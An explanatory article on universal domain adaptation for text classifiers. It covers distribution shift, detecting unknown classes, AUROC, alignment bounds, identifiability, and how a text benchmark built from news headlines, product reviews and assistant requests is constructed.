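# Testing whether text models adapt to new domains and reject what they cannot handle

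## Adapting to unfamiliar text and rejecting it

Universal domain adaptation is the machine-learning problem of making a classifier work on data that differ from its training data in two ways at once. Some new items look unfamiliar but belong to classes in the training data, and the classifier should still label them correctly. Other items belong to classes absent from the training data, and it should mark these "unknown". The developers have no labels for the new data and do not know in advance which classes the old and new data share. Computer-vision researchers posed the problem in 2019, and a benchmark for text followed in 2023.

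Suppose a news site's developers train a classifier on headlines from 2018, each labelled with its section (politics, sport, travel or weddings), and use it to sort new headlines in 2020. The site still covers sport, but the sport headlines are now about matches in empty stadiums. It also runs headlines about COVID-19, which fit none of the four sections. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) also uses the pandemic to show how new classes arise in text. Journalists began to cover it only after the outbreak in December 2019, so a classifier from before that date is likely to put an article about it under one of its old topics. The survey's other examples include a chatbot built for requests such as "book flight" that receives "play music".

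The headlines of 2018 form the source domain, the labelled data from which the classifier learns. The headlines of 2020 form the target domain, the unlabelled data from a different distribution on which the developers use the classifier. *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024) represents the source as a set of pairs (x, y), each a text with its label, and the target as a set of texts x alone. Cₛ is the set of source classes and Cₜ is the set of target classes. Classes in both sets are common, and classes in only one are private. COVID-19 is target-private, and weddings is source-private if the site has closed that section by 2020. A target headline from a common class is a transferable input, and one from a target-private class is an unknown input. With politics, sport and travel as the common classes, the model should assign each 2020 headline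 to one of those three sections or label it "unknown".

### From a headline to a score

Most current text classifiers start with an encoder, a pretrained neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with related content tend to get vectors that lie close together. A final layer turns the vector into one score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

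pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a classifier gives a headline scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for politics, sport, travel and weddings, the softmax probabilities are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, and it labels the headline politics. The four probabilities always add up to one, and the formula has no term for "none of these", so a headline about COVID-19 also ends up in one of the four sections.

The size of the largest probability may still indicate that a topic is new. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using this maximum softmax probability as a detector, with lower values meaning that the input is more likely to come from outside the training distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution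 detection" and describes the score as useful for images, language and speech, with much room for improvement. The score's weakness is that classifiers can be overconfident, assigning an item from an unknown class to a known class with high confidence, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out. For example, a headline about a stadium that has become a field hospital could easily get a high probability for sport.

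To use such a score, developers pick a threshold and flag every headline that scores below it. The errors depend on the threshold, so researchers often evaluate the score itself by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, that curve plots the share of unknown inputs that a detector flags against the share of transferable inputs that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unknown input as stranger than a randomly chosen transferable one.

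If three transferable headlines have maximum probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown headlines about COVID-19 have 0.7 and 0.4, there are six pairs of one transferable and one unknown headline. The unknown headline has the lower probability in five of them, all except 0.7 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A detector that scores at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

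Accuracy would be misleading here. If one headline in fifty is about the new topic, a detector that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. Its AUROC is 50%, which is a fairer measure. But Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal either when one group is much larger than the other. If another detector, at some threshold, flags 90% of unknown headlines and 10% of transferable ones, then among 1,000 headlines it flags 18 of the 20 unknown ones and 98 of the other 980, so most of its alarms are false. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it would be the same if half of the headlines were unknown.

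### Four ways the later text can differ

A classifier learns from a joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each text x occurs with each label y. Distribution shift is a difference in that distribution between training and use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even large pretrained models can make unacceptable errors under such shifts. The joint distribution can be written as P(x) times P(y | x), or as P(y) times P(x | y), and three of the standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor in a product while the other stays fixed.

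Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while the relationship between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. The headline about a match in an empty stadium is an example. Its wording would have looked odd in 2018, but any editor then would have filed it under sport. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons of them.

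In label shift, the frequencies of the classes, P(y), change, while the texts within each class look the same as before. In an election year, for example, politics might rise from 20% to 40% of headlines while travel falls from 20% to 10%. This is the easiest change to correct if the new frequencies can be estimated. The correction multiplies each class's predicted probability by its new frequency, divides by the old one, and rescales the results to add up to one. A headline with predicted probabilities of 40% for politics and 60% for travel then gets 73% for politics.

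Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), or what a label means. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) describes it as a situation where identical inputs may have different labels at different times. For example, the news site might decide in 2020 to move stories about Olympic host cities from sport to travel, which would change the correct label for the same headline. The correct label can also vary by place. In an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), whether an article is local or world news depends on where the newspaper is.

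Unlabelled target text helps little against concept drift. If P(x) has stayed the same, the headlines of 2020 look exactly like those of 2018, so a model cannot tell from them that the site has changed its rules for filing them into sections. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case of a two-class task in which every label flips, so that the old and new tasks directly contradict each other. A method that adapts without target labels therefore has to assume that section names still mean roughly what they used to.

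The fourth change, which Yang and colleagues call semantic shift, is in the set of classes itself. It resembles label shift, since the frequency of COVID-19 headlines rises from zero, but the correction for label shift fails because it would require dividing by the old frequency of zero. The source also has no examples from which a model could learn what such headlines look like. Yang and colleagues also use "label shift" for the arrival of new classes, while Holzinger and Colletti use it for changed frequencies, as above.

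New classes and new wording can occur independently. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes. In its example, an image system may be shown a bicycle for the first time, or familiar objects at night. The first case requires a detector of new categories. In the second, the categories are known, but performance is still likely to suffer.

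Text in real archives seldom changes in only one way at a time. The pandemic brought a new topic, changed the wording of sport headlines and presumably left less travel to write about. Holzinger and Colletti make the same point about drift, and in one of their datasets, which contains scientific titles and abstracts from 2000 to 2025, both the mix of subjects and the terminology change. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on natural language processing, has a separate category for studies with multiple shifts.

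### What each task assumes about the classes

Domain adaptation methods use labelled source data together with target data, which is unlabelled in the settings discussed here. Many of them train the encoder so that the vectors of the two domains overlap, in the hope that what the classifier learned on the source will also hold on the target. Overlap is desirable when the two domains have the same classes, as when both years have the same four sections. If the target contains a new class, such as COVID-19 headlines, pulling all the vectors together may move those headlines into sport or travel.

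The traditional version, closed-set domain adaptation, assumes that Cₛ and Cₜ are identical. In 2017, Panareda Busto and Gall introduced open-set domain adaptation, for targets with classes that the source lacks. In 2018, Cao and colleagues introduced partial domain adaptation, for targets with only some of the source classes. Songcan Chen (2022) connects the partial version with the arrival of very large labelled image collections, which a developer can use as the source even if the application needs only a few of their classes.

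Each of these versions requires the developer to know which case applies, which is hard to find out when the target is unlabelled. *GLC++* (2024) makes this the main argument for the universal version. To find out whether weddings has disappeared and whether a new topic has arrived, somebody would have to read through the headlines of 2020, which is the work that adaptation should save. A wrong guess can also hurt performance. *GLC++* points to a method designed for private classes on both sides that did worse than the unadapted source model when the target merely lacked some source classes. *Universal Domain Adaptation through Self Supervision* similarly objects that open-set methods assume unknown inputs are present and can fail when there are none.

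Two other tasks deal with unknown inputs without adapting the model. Costache and colleagues define open-set text classification as classifying texts from the classes a model was trained on and labeling everything else "unknown", without any prior information about the new classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is closely related. Yang and colleagues regard the two as the same problem in most classification settings, but tested differently. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for instance by holding back some news sections, while OOD researchers train on one dataset and use others as the unfamiliar inputs, for instance product reviews for a classifier of headlines. OOD researchers also allow extra training data, such as a collection of known outliers, which open-set researchers discourage.

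| Task | Assumed classes in the target | Unlabelled target data in training | Treatment of an unknown input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set domain adaptation | Exactly the source classes | Yes | Gives it a source label |
| Partial domain adaptation | Only some of the source classes | Yes | Gives it a source label |
| Open-set domain adaptation | All source classes and some new ones | Yes | Flags it |
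| Universal domain adaptation | Any overlap, not known in advance | Yes | Flags it |
| OOD detection | Source classes and possibly others | Usually not | Flags it |
| Open-set text classification | Source classes and possibly others | No | Flags it |

Researchers differ somewhat on how much OOD detection should flag. *Universal Domain Adaptation for Robust Handling of Distributional Shifts in NLP* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes its aim as catching every input from the shifted distribution. By that definition, a good detector would reject both the empty-stadium headline and the COVID-19 headline, and an editor would have to file them by hand. Yang and colleagues say that most of the field wants to detect only new classes, and that a model facing both kinds of shift should detect the new classes while remaining robust to the changed inputs. This is close to the goal of universal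 adaptation, except that a universal method can also use the unlabelled headlines from 2020 before making its predictions.

### From images to text

*Universal Domain Adaptation* (You, Long and colleagues, 2019), presented at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, posed the problem. Earlier work had concentrated on the domain gap, the loss caused by differences between the domains. The researchers argued that private classes add a category gap, and that a method should handle both gaps without being told anything about the label sets. They also wanted it to work across a wide range of commonness, which they defined as the number of common classes divided by the number of distinct classes across both domains. The news site has three common classes out of five, so its commonness is 0.6. Their Universal Adaptation Network estimates how transferable each item is, and they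 reported that it outperformed closed-set, partial and open-set methods in the new setting.

*Universal Domain Adaptation through Self Supervision* objects that You and colleagues, in the first tests of universal adaptation, applied their method only to a mixture of the partial and open-set cases, where each domain has private classes. It argues that a universal method should also work in the closed-set, partial and open-set cases, and *GLC++* uses "universal" in the same broad sense. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Geometric Anchor Correspondence Mining with Uncertainty Modeling*, list the mixture separately as open-partial adaptation. When a paper claims success at universal adaptation, it is therefore worth checking which overlaps its experiments included.

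Much of the research uses images. *Target Semantics Clustering via Text Representations for Robust Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) also studies images, using text vectors from a vision-language model to describe groups of them. *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025) extended the problem to time series.

Kim and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the problem had not yet been explored for text. They divided the target distribution into H, which shares its classes with the source, and I, which does not. A good model applies what it has learned to H and flags inputs from I. One of their four datasets closely resembles the news site described above. Its source is *HuffPost* headlines from 2012, and each year of headlines from 2013 to 2017 is a separate target.

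## What makes an input unknown and not merely different

A target input is unknown if its correct label is missing from Cₛ and transferable otherwise, however strange or ordinary its wording. The same headline can therefore be unknown or transferable depending on which classes the developers chose. A headline about a vaccine trial is unknown to the news site's classifier, but it would be transferable if the site had had a health section in 2018.

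An old topic in new vocabulary is easy to judge by this definition. The headline about the match in an empty stadium, for example, still belongs to sport. A new topic in old vocabulary is harder to judge. Every word of "Cruise passengers wait another week to go ashore" could come from a 2018 travel headline, but the headline is unknown if the editors file it under COVID-19. A classifier that reads only the headline may be unable to detect this.

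A class can also split in two. Suppose by 2020 the site has replaced politics with "elections" and "government". Under a literal reading of the definition, every political headline is now unknown, because neither new name is in Cₛ. Developers would seldom want this, since "politics" is still a correct, if coarser, label. If they map both new sections back to politics, the same headlines become transferable. The definition doesn't specify whether to do this, so whoever builds a test set has to decide.

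Finally, a headline such as "Senator opens Olympic stadium" fits both politics and sport. Both classes are common, so the headline is transferable, but a classifier may give each class just under 50%, and a detector based on the largest probability may then flag it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found this problem in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty reached an AUROC of only about 60% at telling photographs that fit several known classes from photographs of new classes. A headline about a match postponed because players have COVID-19 fits one old section and one new one, so it has no definite status until an editor picks a section.

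### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divided the features of a text into semantic features, which correlate with the label, and background features, which don't. In both film and book reviews, semantic features such as "best" and "beautifully" indicate a positive review, while background features such as "movie" and "book" differ between the two. Background shift is a change mainly in the background features, and semantic shift is a change mainly in the semantic features, such as when new classes appear. Many later papers, such as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), call background shift "covariate shift".

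The division predicts which detectors will notice which change. Write φₛ for the semantic features of a text x and φ_b for its background features, and assume that the two are independent. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(φₛ | y) · p(φ_b | y) · p(y)

The middle factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. An ideal classifier therefore gives the same probabilities whatever the background, and its confidence cannot reveal a background shift. A language model's estimate of p(x), the probability of the text itself, depends on both groups of features.

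To test this on real text, Arora and colleagues used 14 pairs of English datasets, each pairing a familiar dataset with an unfamiliar one. One detector used the maximum softmax probability of RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder they trained further as a classifier. The other used the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model of similar size trained further on the same texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each successive piece of a text. The table shows five of the pairs.

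| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Main shift | AUROC, classifier confidence | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest *HuffPost* sections | The other 36 sections | Semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Four classes of Wikipedia entries | Ten other classes | Semantic | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 67.1% | 77.9% |
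| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 76.5% | 68.0% |

The classifier's confidence did better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, the exception being the last row. The pattern was the same when the researchers controlled the amount of change. Appending more unrelated text to film reviews helped perplexity, and moving more news sections from the familiar to the unfamiliar side helped the classifier. Both models had little more than 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With versions about three times as large, the classifier caught up considerably on one background pair, but the results on the news sections barely changed.

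Arora and colleagues also trained a simple word-count model on labelled examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar data, which no real detector would have. They meant this to approximate the best possible result. The model scored at least 96.7% on the background pairs but only 72.0% on the news sections, where the classifier's confidence scored higher. Word counts evidently do not separate new *HuffPost* sections from old ones well. This would be expected if many new topics use the same words as old ones, although the shortness of headlines may also contribute.

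Perplexity can fail to flag unfamiliar text that is repetitive. On sentence pairs from a stress test for antonyms, its AUROC was 4.5%, far below chance. The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, and language models predict repeated text easily, so the unfamiliar examples looked more normal than the familiar ones.

Semantic shift in this sense covers more than new classes. Arora and colleagues also include a set of film reviews that annotators edited slightly to reverse the sentiment, which contain no new class. In news, a phrase like "behind closed doors" may indicate the section, so a change in how sport headlines are written can involve semantic features too. The researchers call the clean split into two groups a simplification.

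### The case for a conflict between adaptation and detection

There is an argument that the two jobs of a universal method, adapting to new wording and detecting new classes, interfere with each other:

1. Adaptation trains the encoder to give source and target texts similar vectors, so that one classifier works on both.
2. The detector receives a text only as that vector, or as class scores computed from it.
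3. If the encoder has removed a difference between texts, the detector can no longer use it.
4. Without target labels, the training procedure cannot tell whether a difference comes from new wording or from a new class, so it removes some of both.

If all four premises hold, better adaptation can make detection worse. Training a model to be unsure about strange inputs can also make adaptation worse, because the model may become unsure about familiar classes in a new form.

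Li, Lu and colleagues observed this second effect. They trained an image classifier on ten classes, once normally and once with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images and trains the model to give every class equal probability on them. Outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes on most of their tests but reduced accuracy on altered images of the known classes by over 10%. This is a trade-off between the two jobs, though the experiment used only images and one kind of intervention.

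The sentiment experiments of Arora and colleagues also seem to support the argument. Their classifier for film reviews was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews, but its confidence was little better than chance at detecting the Yelp reviews. The better a classifier handles a new domain, the more confident it is there, which makes its confidence less useful for detecting the change.

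However, this is a conflict only if the goal is to flag every changed input. Yelp reviews are positive or negative, just like film reviews, so they are transferable and a universal method should classify them. Not flagging them is therefore the correct result, and a threshold on perplexity would have needlessly rejected most of them. Arora and colleagues suggest that adaptation may be the better response when the shift is mainly in the background.

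### The objection that the two jobs use different features

The weakest premise is the last one. If new wording changes one set of features and a new class changes another, an encoder can discard the first and keep the second, and then nothing forces a trade-off. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, analyse a mathematical model of this situation. (They use "background shift" more broadly than Arora and colleagues, for any change in the distribution of the known classes, including label shift.)

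One model of the problem has a single known class. Its source vectors scatter around a point μ and its target vectors around −μ, so the domain changes along the direction μ. The new class scatters around −η, in a separate direction. One candidate method is a domain discriminator, a classifier trained to tell source from target, which treats the inputs that look most like the target as new. The other is a constrained rule that, in its general form, flags as few source inputs as possible while flagging at least a set share of target inputs.

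Chaudhari and colleagues prove that, when the new class is rare and the change in the known class is much larger than the difference introduced by the new class, with high probability the discriminator has an AUROC below 50% and the constrained rule has one above 90%. Features that could detect the new class are available, but the discriminator relies on the largest difference between the domains, which is the changed appearance of the known class. It therefore ranks transferable inputs as stranger than unknown ones.

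CoLOR, a practical version of the constrained rule, reportedly also outperformed existing methods on images and on Amazon reviews. In the review experiment, the classes are product categories, the sentiment of the reviews changes between source and target, and the new class is a category absent from the source. Sentiment and product category are about as separate as two properties of a text can be, so this test suits the objection well. In a news archive, where a pandemic adds a topic and also changes how journalists write about sport and travel, the new topic and the changes in existing coverage are likely to share more vocabulary.

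Another difficulty for the objection is that the encoder may never have learned the features that a detector needs. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' vectors almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and a detector based on distance between vectors scored an AUROC of 53.7%. This overlap occurred without any adaptation. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. A classifier for politics and sport may similarly have no feature that separates public health from politics.

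The conflict can be avoided, but only with an encoder that represents the new class separately and a method that finds the right difference. Neither is guaranteed, and a common way of adapting makes that difference harder to find.

### Why aligning everything hides the new class

Alignment is the usual name for making the source and target vectors overlap. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard justification for it in 2010 with an upper bound on the target error of a classifier h:

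ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the target error, which the developers cannot measure because they have no target labels. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the source error, which they can measure. The second, ½ d(S, T), is the distance between the domains. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the permitted family, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Estimating it requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

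To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. If the source error is 5%, the distance term 8% and λ 2%, the target error is at most 15%.

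Alignment reduces the distance term, which is useful as long as λ stays small. But λ cannot stay small if the target has a new class. If 30% of the headlines in 2020 are about COVID-19, a classifier that can only answer with old section names gets all of those headlines wrong, so λ is at least 30%. Giving the classifier an extra answer, "unknown", doesn't help once the alignment is complete.

Suppose the source is half politics and half sport, and the target is 35% politics, 35% sport and 30% COVID-19. After perfect alignment, every region of the vector space holds the same share of source headlines as of target headlines. A region containing only COVID-19 would hold 30% of the target and none of the source, so no such region can exist. The politics region must hold half of the target, but politics makes up only 35% of the target, so COVID-19 headlines fill the other 15 points. The same goes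 for sport. In each region, 30% of the target headlines are now unknown, and a detector that compares them with the source would not flag them as unusual. This is a favourable case, since it assumes that every politics or sport headline ends up in the region for its topic.

*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) reports that removing the loss terms meant to align the domains improved existing open-set methods, as did varying the threshold. In these experiments the known classes looked the same in both domains, so there was no difference for alignment to correct. The result confirms that alignment can do harm, but it doesn't show that alignment would be useless where the wording has changed.

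One remedy is to align only the classes that the source and target share. In *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) warn that unknown inputs cause negative transfer, meaning adaptation that lowers performance, unless a method excludes them first. They quote an open-set bound by Fang whose distance term compares the source with only the part of the target that belongs to shared classes. The bound also includes an open-set difference, which is low when a classifier flags many target inputs and few source inputs as unknown. This criterion resembles the constrained rule of Chaudhari and colleagues.

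Li, Pu and colleagues derive a similar bound for the universal case, but computing its distance term requires labels for the target inputs, including which of them are unknown. Their method therefore guesses labels, starting with the inputs it is most confident about, aligns the classes using those guesses, and repeats. Confident mistakes at the start can carry over into the alignment. They tested the method on six image datasets but not on text.

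### What unlabelled target data cannot settle

More unlabelled headlines would make such guesses more precise, but the guesses would still depend on an assumption. Suppose, for example, that sport is the only section in the source, and that 80% of its headlines are about matches and 20% about stadiums. In the target, 40% are about matches and 60% about stadiums, some of which may now be field hospitals. Each of the following explanations fits these figures exactly. The last two columns show percentages of the whole target.

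| Explanation | Share of sport | Match headlines (sport + new class) | Stadium headlines (sport + new class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport has changed and there is no new class | 100% | 40 + 0 | 60 + 0 |
| The new class has only stadium headlines | 50% | 40 + 0 | 10 + 50 |
| The new class has both kinds | 25% | 20 + 20 | 5 + 55 |
| Everything in the target is new | 0% | 0 + 40 | 0 + 60 |

A billion unlabelled headlines would let the developers estimate the 40% and the 60% very precisely, but would not help them choose a row. Statisticians say the share of the new class is not identified.

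Garg and colleagues rule out the first row by assuming open-set label shift, which is label shift in which a new class may also appear. Under this assumption, the texts within each known class keep their old distribution, so sport must still have four match headlines for every stadium headline. The other three rows also satisfy the assumption, so it is not enough on its own.

Garg and colleagues prove that a condition they call weak positivity is necessary. It requires a set of texts that the new class never produces and within which the distributions of the known classes are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). They also show that the condition is not sufficient by constructing a case in which two different sets of texts meet it but lead to different answers.

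Either of two stronger conditions is enough. Under strong positivity, each known class produces some texts that no other class, known or new, produces. If only sport produces match headlines, only the second row of the table is left. Under separability, the new class never produces the kinds of text that the known classes produce.

Even when the shares are fixed, it may be unclear whether a particular headline is unknown. In the second row, 50 of every 60 stadium headlines are new, so a stadium headline is unknown with probability 5/6. A detector that uses only the kind of headline can therefore reach an expected accuracy of at most 5/6 on stadium headlines.

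Garg and colleagues used these ideas in a method called PULSE, which first estimates the new proportions of the known classes and then separates the new class from them. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, PULSE was 62.2% accurate on the target domain, compared with 43.4% for an earlier open-set adaptation method and 39.3% for the unadapted source classifier. The researchers created both domains by randomly dividing posts from the same classes, so the data met the open-set label shift assumption by design.

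Real sport headlines do change, and Chaudhari and colleagues prove that strong positivity is not enough once the texts within known classes can shift. For any algorithm, there are cases that satisfy strong positivity and that a perfect classifier could solve, but in which the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%. They instead assume that the new class is separable from the known ones and that every kind of text from a class shared by both domains that occurs in the target also has some chance of occurring in the source.

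This second requirement, called support overlap, is doubtful for the words of a text, since no headline from 2018 mentioned lockdown rules for footballers. It may hold better for vectors, if the encoder places such a headline near older football headlines. Adaptation would then help detection by making changed sport headlines look like sport again.

The same gap makes thresholds hard to choose. Costache and colleagues explain that the total risk of an open-set classifier is its error on known classes plus its open-space risk, the risk of assigning an input from an unknown class to a known one. Labelled data give an estimate of only the first, and without prior knowledge nobody can say what share of future texts will come from unknown classes.

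### The 2025 critique of detection methods

Li, Lu and colleagues go further and argue that most detectors don't test whether an input comes from a different distribution. Detectors that measure distances between vectors test whether the input has unusual features, and those based on class scores test whether the model is uncertain which known label to give. The dogs that look like cats and the photographs with several correct labels are examples of the resulting errors, which the researchers consider built into the approach.

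In their experiments, common improvements don't remove them. Combining the two kinds of detector helped on some datasets but not others. Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest one, pretrained on images at internet scale, left an error of more than 5% that no detector using its features could avoid. Generative models, which estimate p(x) directly, don't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x comes from another distribution depends on p(x | other) / p(x), and a model of the familiar data estimates only the denominator.

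Their main test on text used BART, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on MultiNLI (the MNLI of the table above) to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the uncertainty-based detectors also accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI and over 92% from QNLI, two other datasets.

SNLI has the same three labels as MultiNLI, so in universal adaptation its examples are transferable and a model should accept them. The SNLI figure counts as a failure only if the goal is to detect any change of dataset. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves insist on choosing between generalising to changed inputs and detecting them, and on distinguishing covariate shift from semantic shift.

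The best reply to the critique is to concede its point about classifiers trained only on familiar data and give the detector more to learn from. A universal method has unlabelled target texts, which mix examples of the new class with the common ones. If the assumptions of Chaudhari and colleagues hold, the ratio of target to source probability is unbounded for unknown inputs and finite for transferable ones, so with unlimited data it would separate them perfectly. Their theorem shows that a plain domain discriminator can still go badly wrong with limited data, so they use the constrained rule.

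Li, Lu and colleagues object that an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unknown inputs that come later. They trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples, and it rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Target data also help with this problem, since unlabelled headlines from 2020 include that year's COVID-19 headlines.

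This reply depends on separability, which the cruise-ship headline violates, and it covers only topics already present in the unlabelled sample. If a topic first appears after the model has been adapted, the criticism by Li, Lu and colleagues applies to the detector again. The detector may still be useful for such topics. The classifier of Arora and colleagues was not trained on the 36 other *HuffPost* sections, yet it was less confident about a random headline from one of them than about a familiar one 78.9% of the time.

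## How a benchmark is built and its difficulty measured

A benchmark for universal adaptation needs labelled source texts and a mixture of transferable and unknown target texts. Researchers must also know the correct label of every target text so they can score the model's answers. Kim and colleagues built their benchmark from four public datasets that already had labels. They divided each dataset into a source and a target, then left some classes out of each side.

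| Dataset | What the model predicts | How source and target differ | Common / source-private / target-private classes | Commonness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HuffPost* headlines | News section | Source from 2012, targets from 2013 to 2017 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 0.27 |
| Amazon reviews | Product category | Positive reviews on one side, negative on the other | 11 / 10 / 10 | 0.35 |
| MASSIVE | Topic of a request to a voice assistant | Different requests within the same topic | 8 / 5 / 5 | 0.44 |
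| CLINC-150 | Topic of a request to an assistant | Different requests within the same topic | 4 / 3 / 3 | 0.40 |

With five target years for *HuffPost*, the four datasets give eight settings.

### Headlines divided by year

The headlines come from *News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022), which contains 210,294 *HuffPost* headlines, each with its date and one of 42 categories. About 200,000 date from before May 2018. *HuffPost* stopped keeping an extensive archive some time after that, so Misra recommends the years 2012 to 2017 for studying change over time, and Kim and colleagues used those years. Testing the classifier on each later year in turn varies its age while keeping the source data and classes the same.

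The change over time is real, since journalists wrote the headlines in those years, but the unknown sections are artificial. A section is target-private because of its place in the alphabet, as explained below, so *HuffPost* may have been publishing it since 2012. *HyperTime* (2023) uses the *HuffPost* data from *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark for shifts over time, and keeps only the categories that appear in every year from 2012 to 2018, so no new classes appear over time. Neither design includes a class that arose from events, as COVID-19 did.

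A benchmark with truly new sections would be hard to build from this archive. Misra's categories include "Arts", "Arts & Culture" and "Culture & Arts" as three separate labels, so some sections that look new may be old ones renamed. Misra also dropped every category with fewer than 1,000 articles, which would remove most topics that had just appeared.

The mix of topics also changed. *HuffPost* published a lot about wellness, parenting and beauty in 2013, but concentrated on politics, world news and entertainment in 2017. The yearly targets may therefore contain label shift as well as new wording, unless the researchers balanced the classes.

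### Reviews divided by sentiment

Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus*, collected product reviews to train models to predict star ratings. Kim and colleagues instead have their classifier predict the product category, and they use the star rating to define the domain. Reviews with one or two stars are negative and those with four or five are positive. They left out three-star reviews. A classifier trained on positive reviews of shoes, for example, has to recognise shoes in negative ones. This tests whether it learned words that describe the product or just words that happy customers use.

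The corpus suits this purpose in two ways. Each star rating makes up a fifth of the reviews, so there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The 200,000 English training reviews also cover 196,745 different products, so a classifier gains little by memorising particular products.

However, no shop would train a classifier only on reviews from satisfied customers. The reviews are also cleaner than ordinary ones, because Keung and colleagues excluded any review with a word that occurred in fewer than 20 other reviews. This filter removes rare names and new slang, which are part of what makes real text unfamiliar.

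Keung and colleagues named 30 common product types and labelled everything else "other", which makes 31 labels. The split used by Kim and colleagues also adds up to 31, so they apparently counted "other" as a class. If "other" is target-private, the unknown inputs include various products, some of which may closely resemble known ones. If it is in the source, the classifier learns a class that means "none of the usual types" and must distinguish it from "unknown".

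### Requests divided by intent

The other two datasets consist of requests to assistants. Each request has an intent, the action that the user wants. For example, the intent of "what is the temperature in new york" is a weather query in *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022). MASSIVE has 60 intents in 18 topics. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC-150, which has 150 intents in ten topics.

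Kim and colleagues have the model predict only the topic of a request, and use the intents to create a change of domain. For each topic that the source and target share, they put half of the intents in the source and half in the target. In CLINC-150, for example, transferring money and paying a bill are both banking intents. If transfers are in the source and bills in the target, the classifier learns about banking from requests like "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" and then has to label a request to pay a bill as banking.

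According to *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020), every CLINC-150 topic has 15 intents, so the halves contain seven and eight. MASSIVE averages only 3.3 intents per topic, so half of a topic may be one or two intents. A classifier trained on a single kind of calendar request can learn little about what calendar requests have in common. This may be one reason MASSIVE has the largest domain gap in the benchmark.

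Kim and colleagues assume that intents within a topic share features, so a model can transfer what it has learned. That assumption makes sense for a system that forwards requests to the right department, which only needs to know that a request is about banking, but less sense for an assistant that has to carry out the request. Larson and colleagues define an out-of-scope request as one that matches none of the intents a system supports, and they warn that treating it as a supported one produces a completely wrong response. By their definition, a request to pay a bill is out of scope for an assistant that can only send money, but the benchmark counts it as transferable.

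Larson and colleagues also collected 1,200 out-of-scope requests from crowd workers, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They object to the common practice of holding out whole classes as unknown inputs, because those inputs come from a few coherent classes that differ substantially from the known ones. Kim and colleagues' benchmark follows this practice. Its split of CLINC-150 uses all ten topics but none of the out-of-scope requests.

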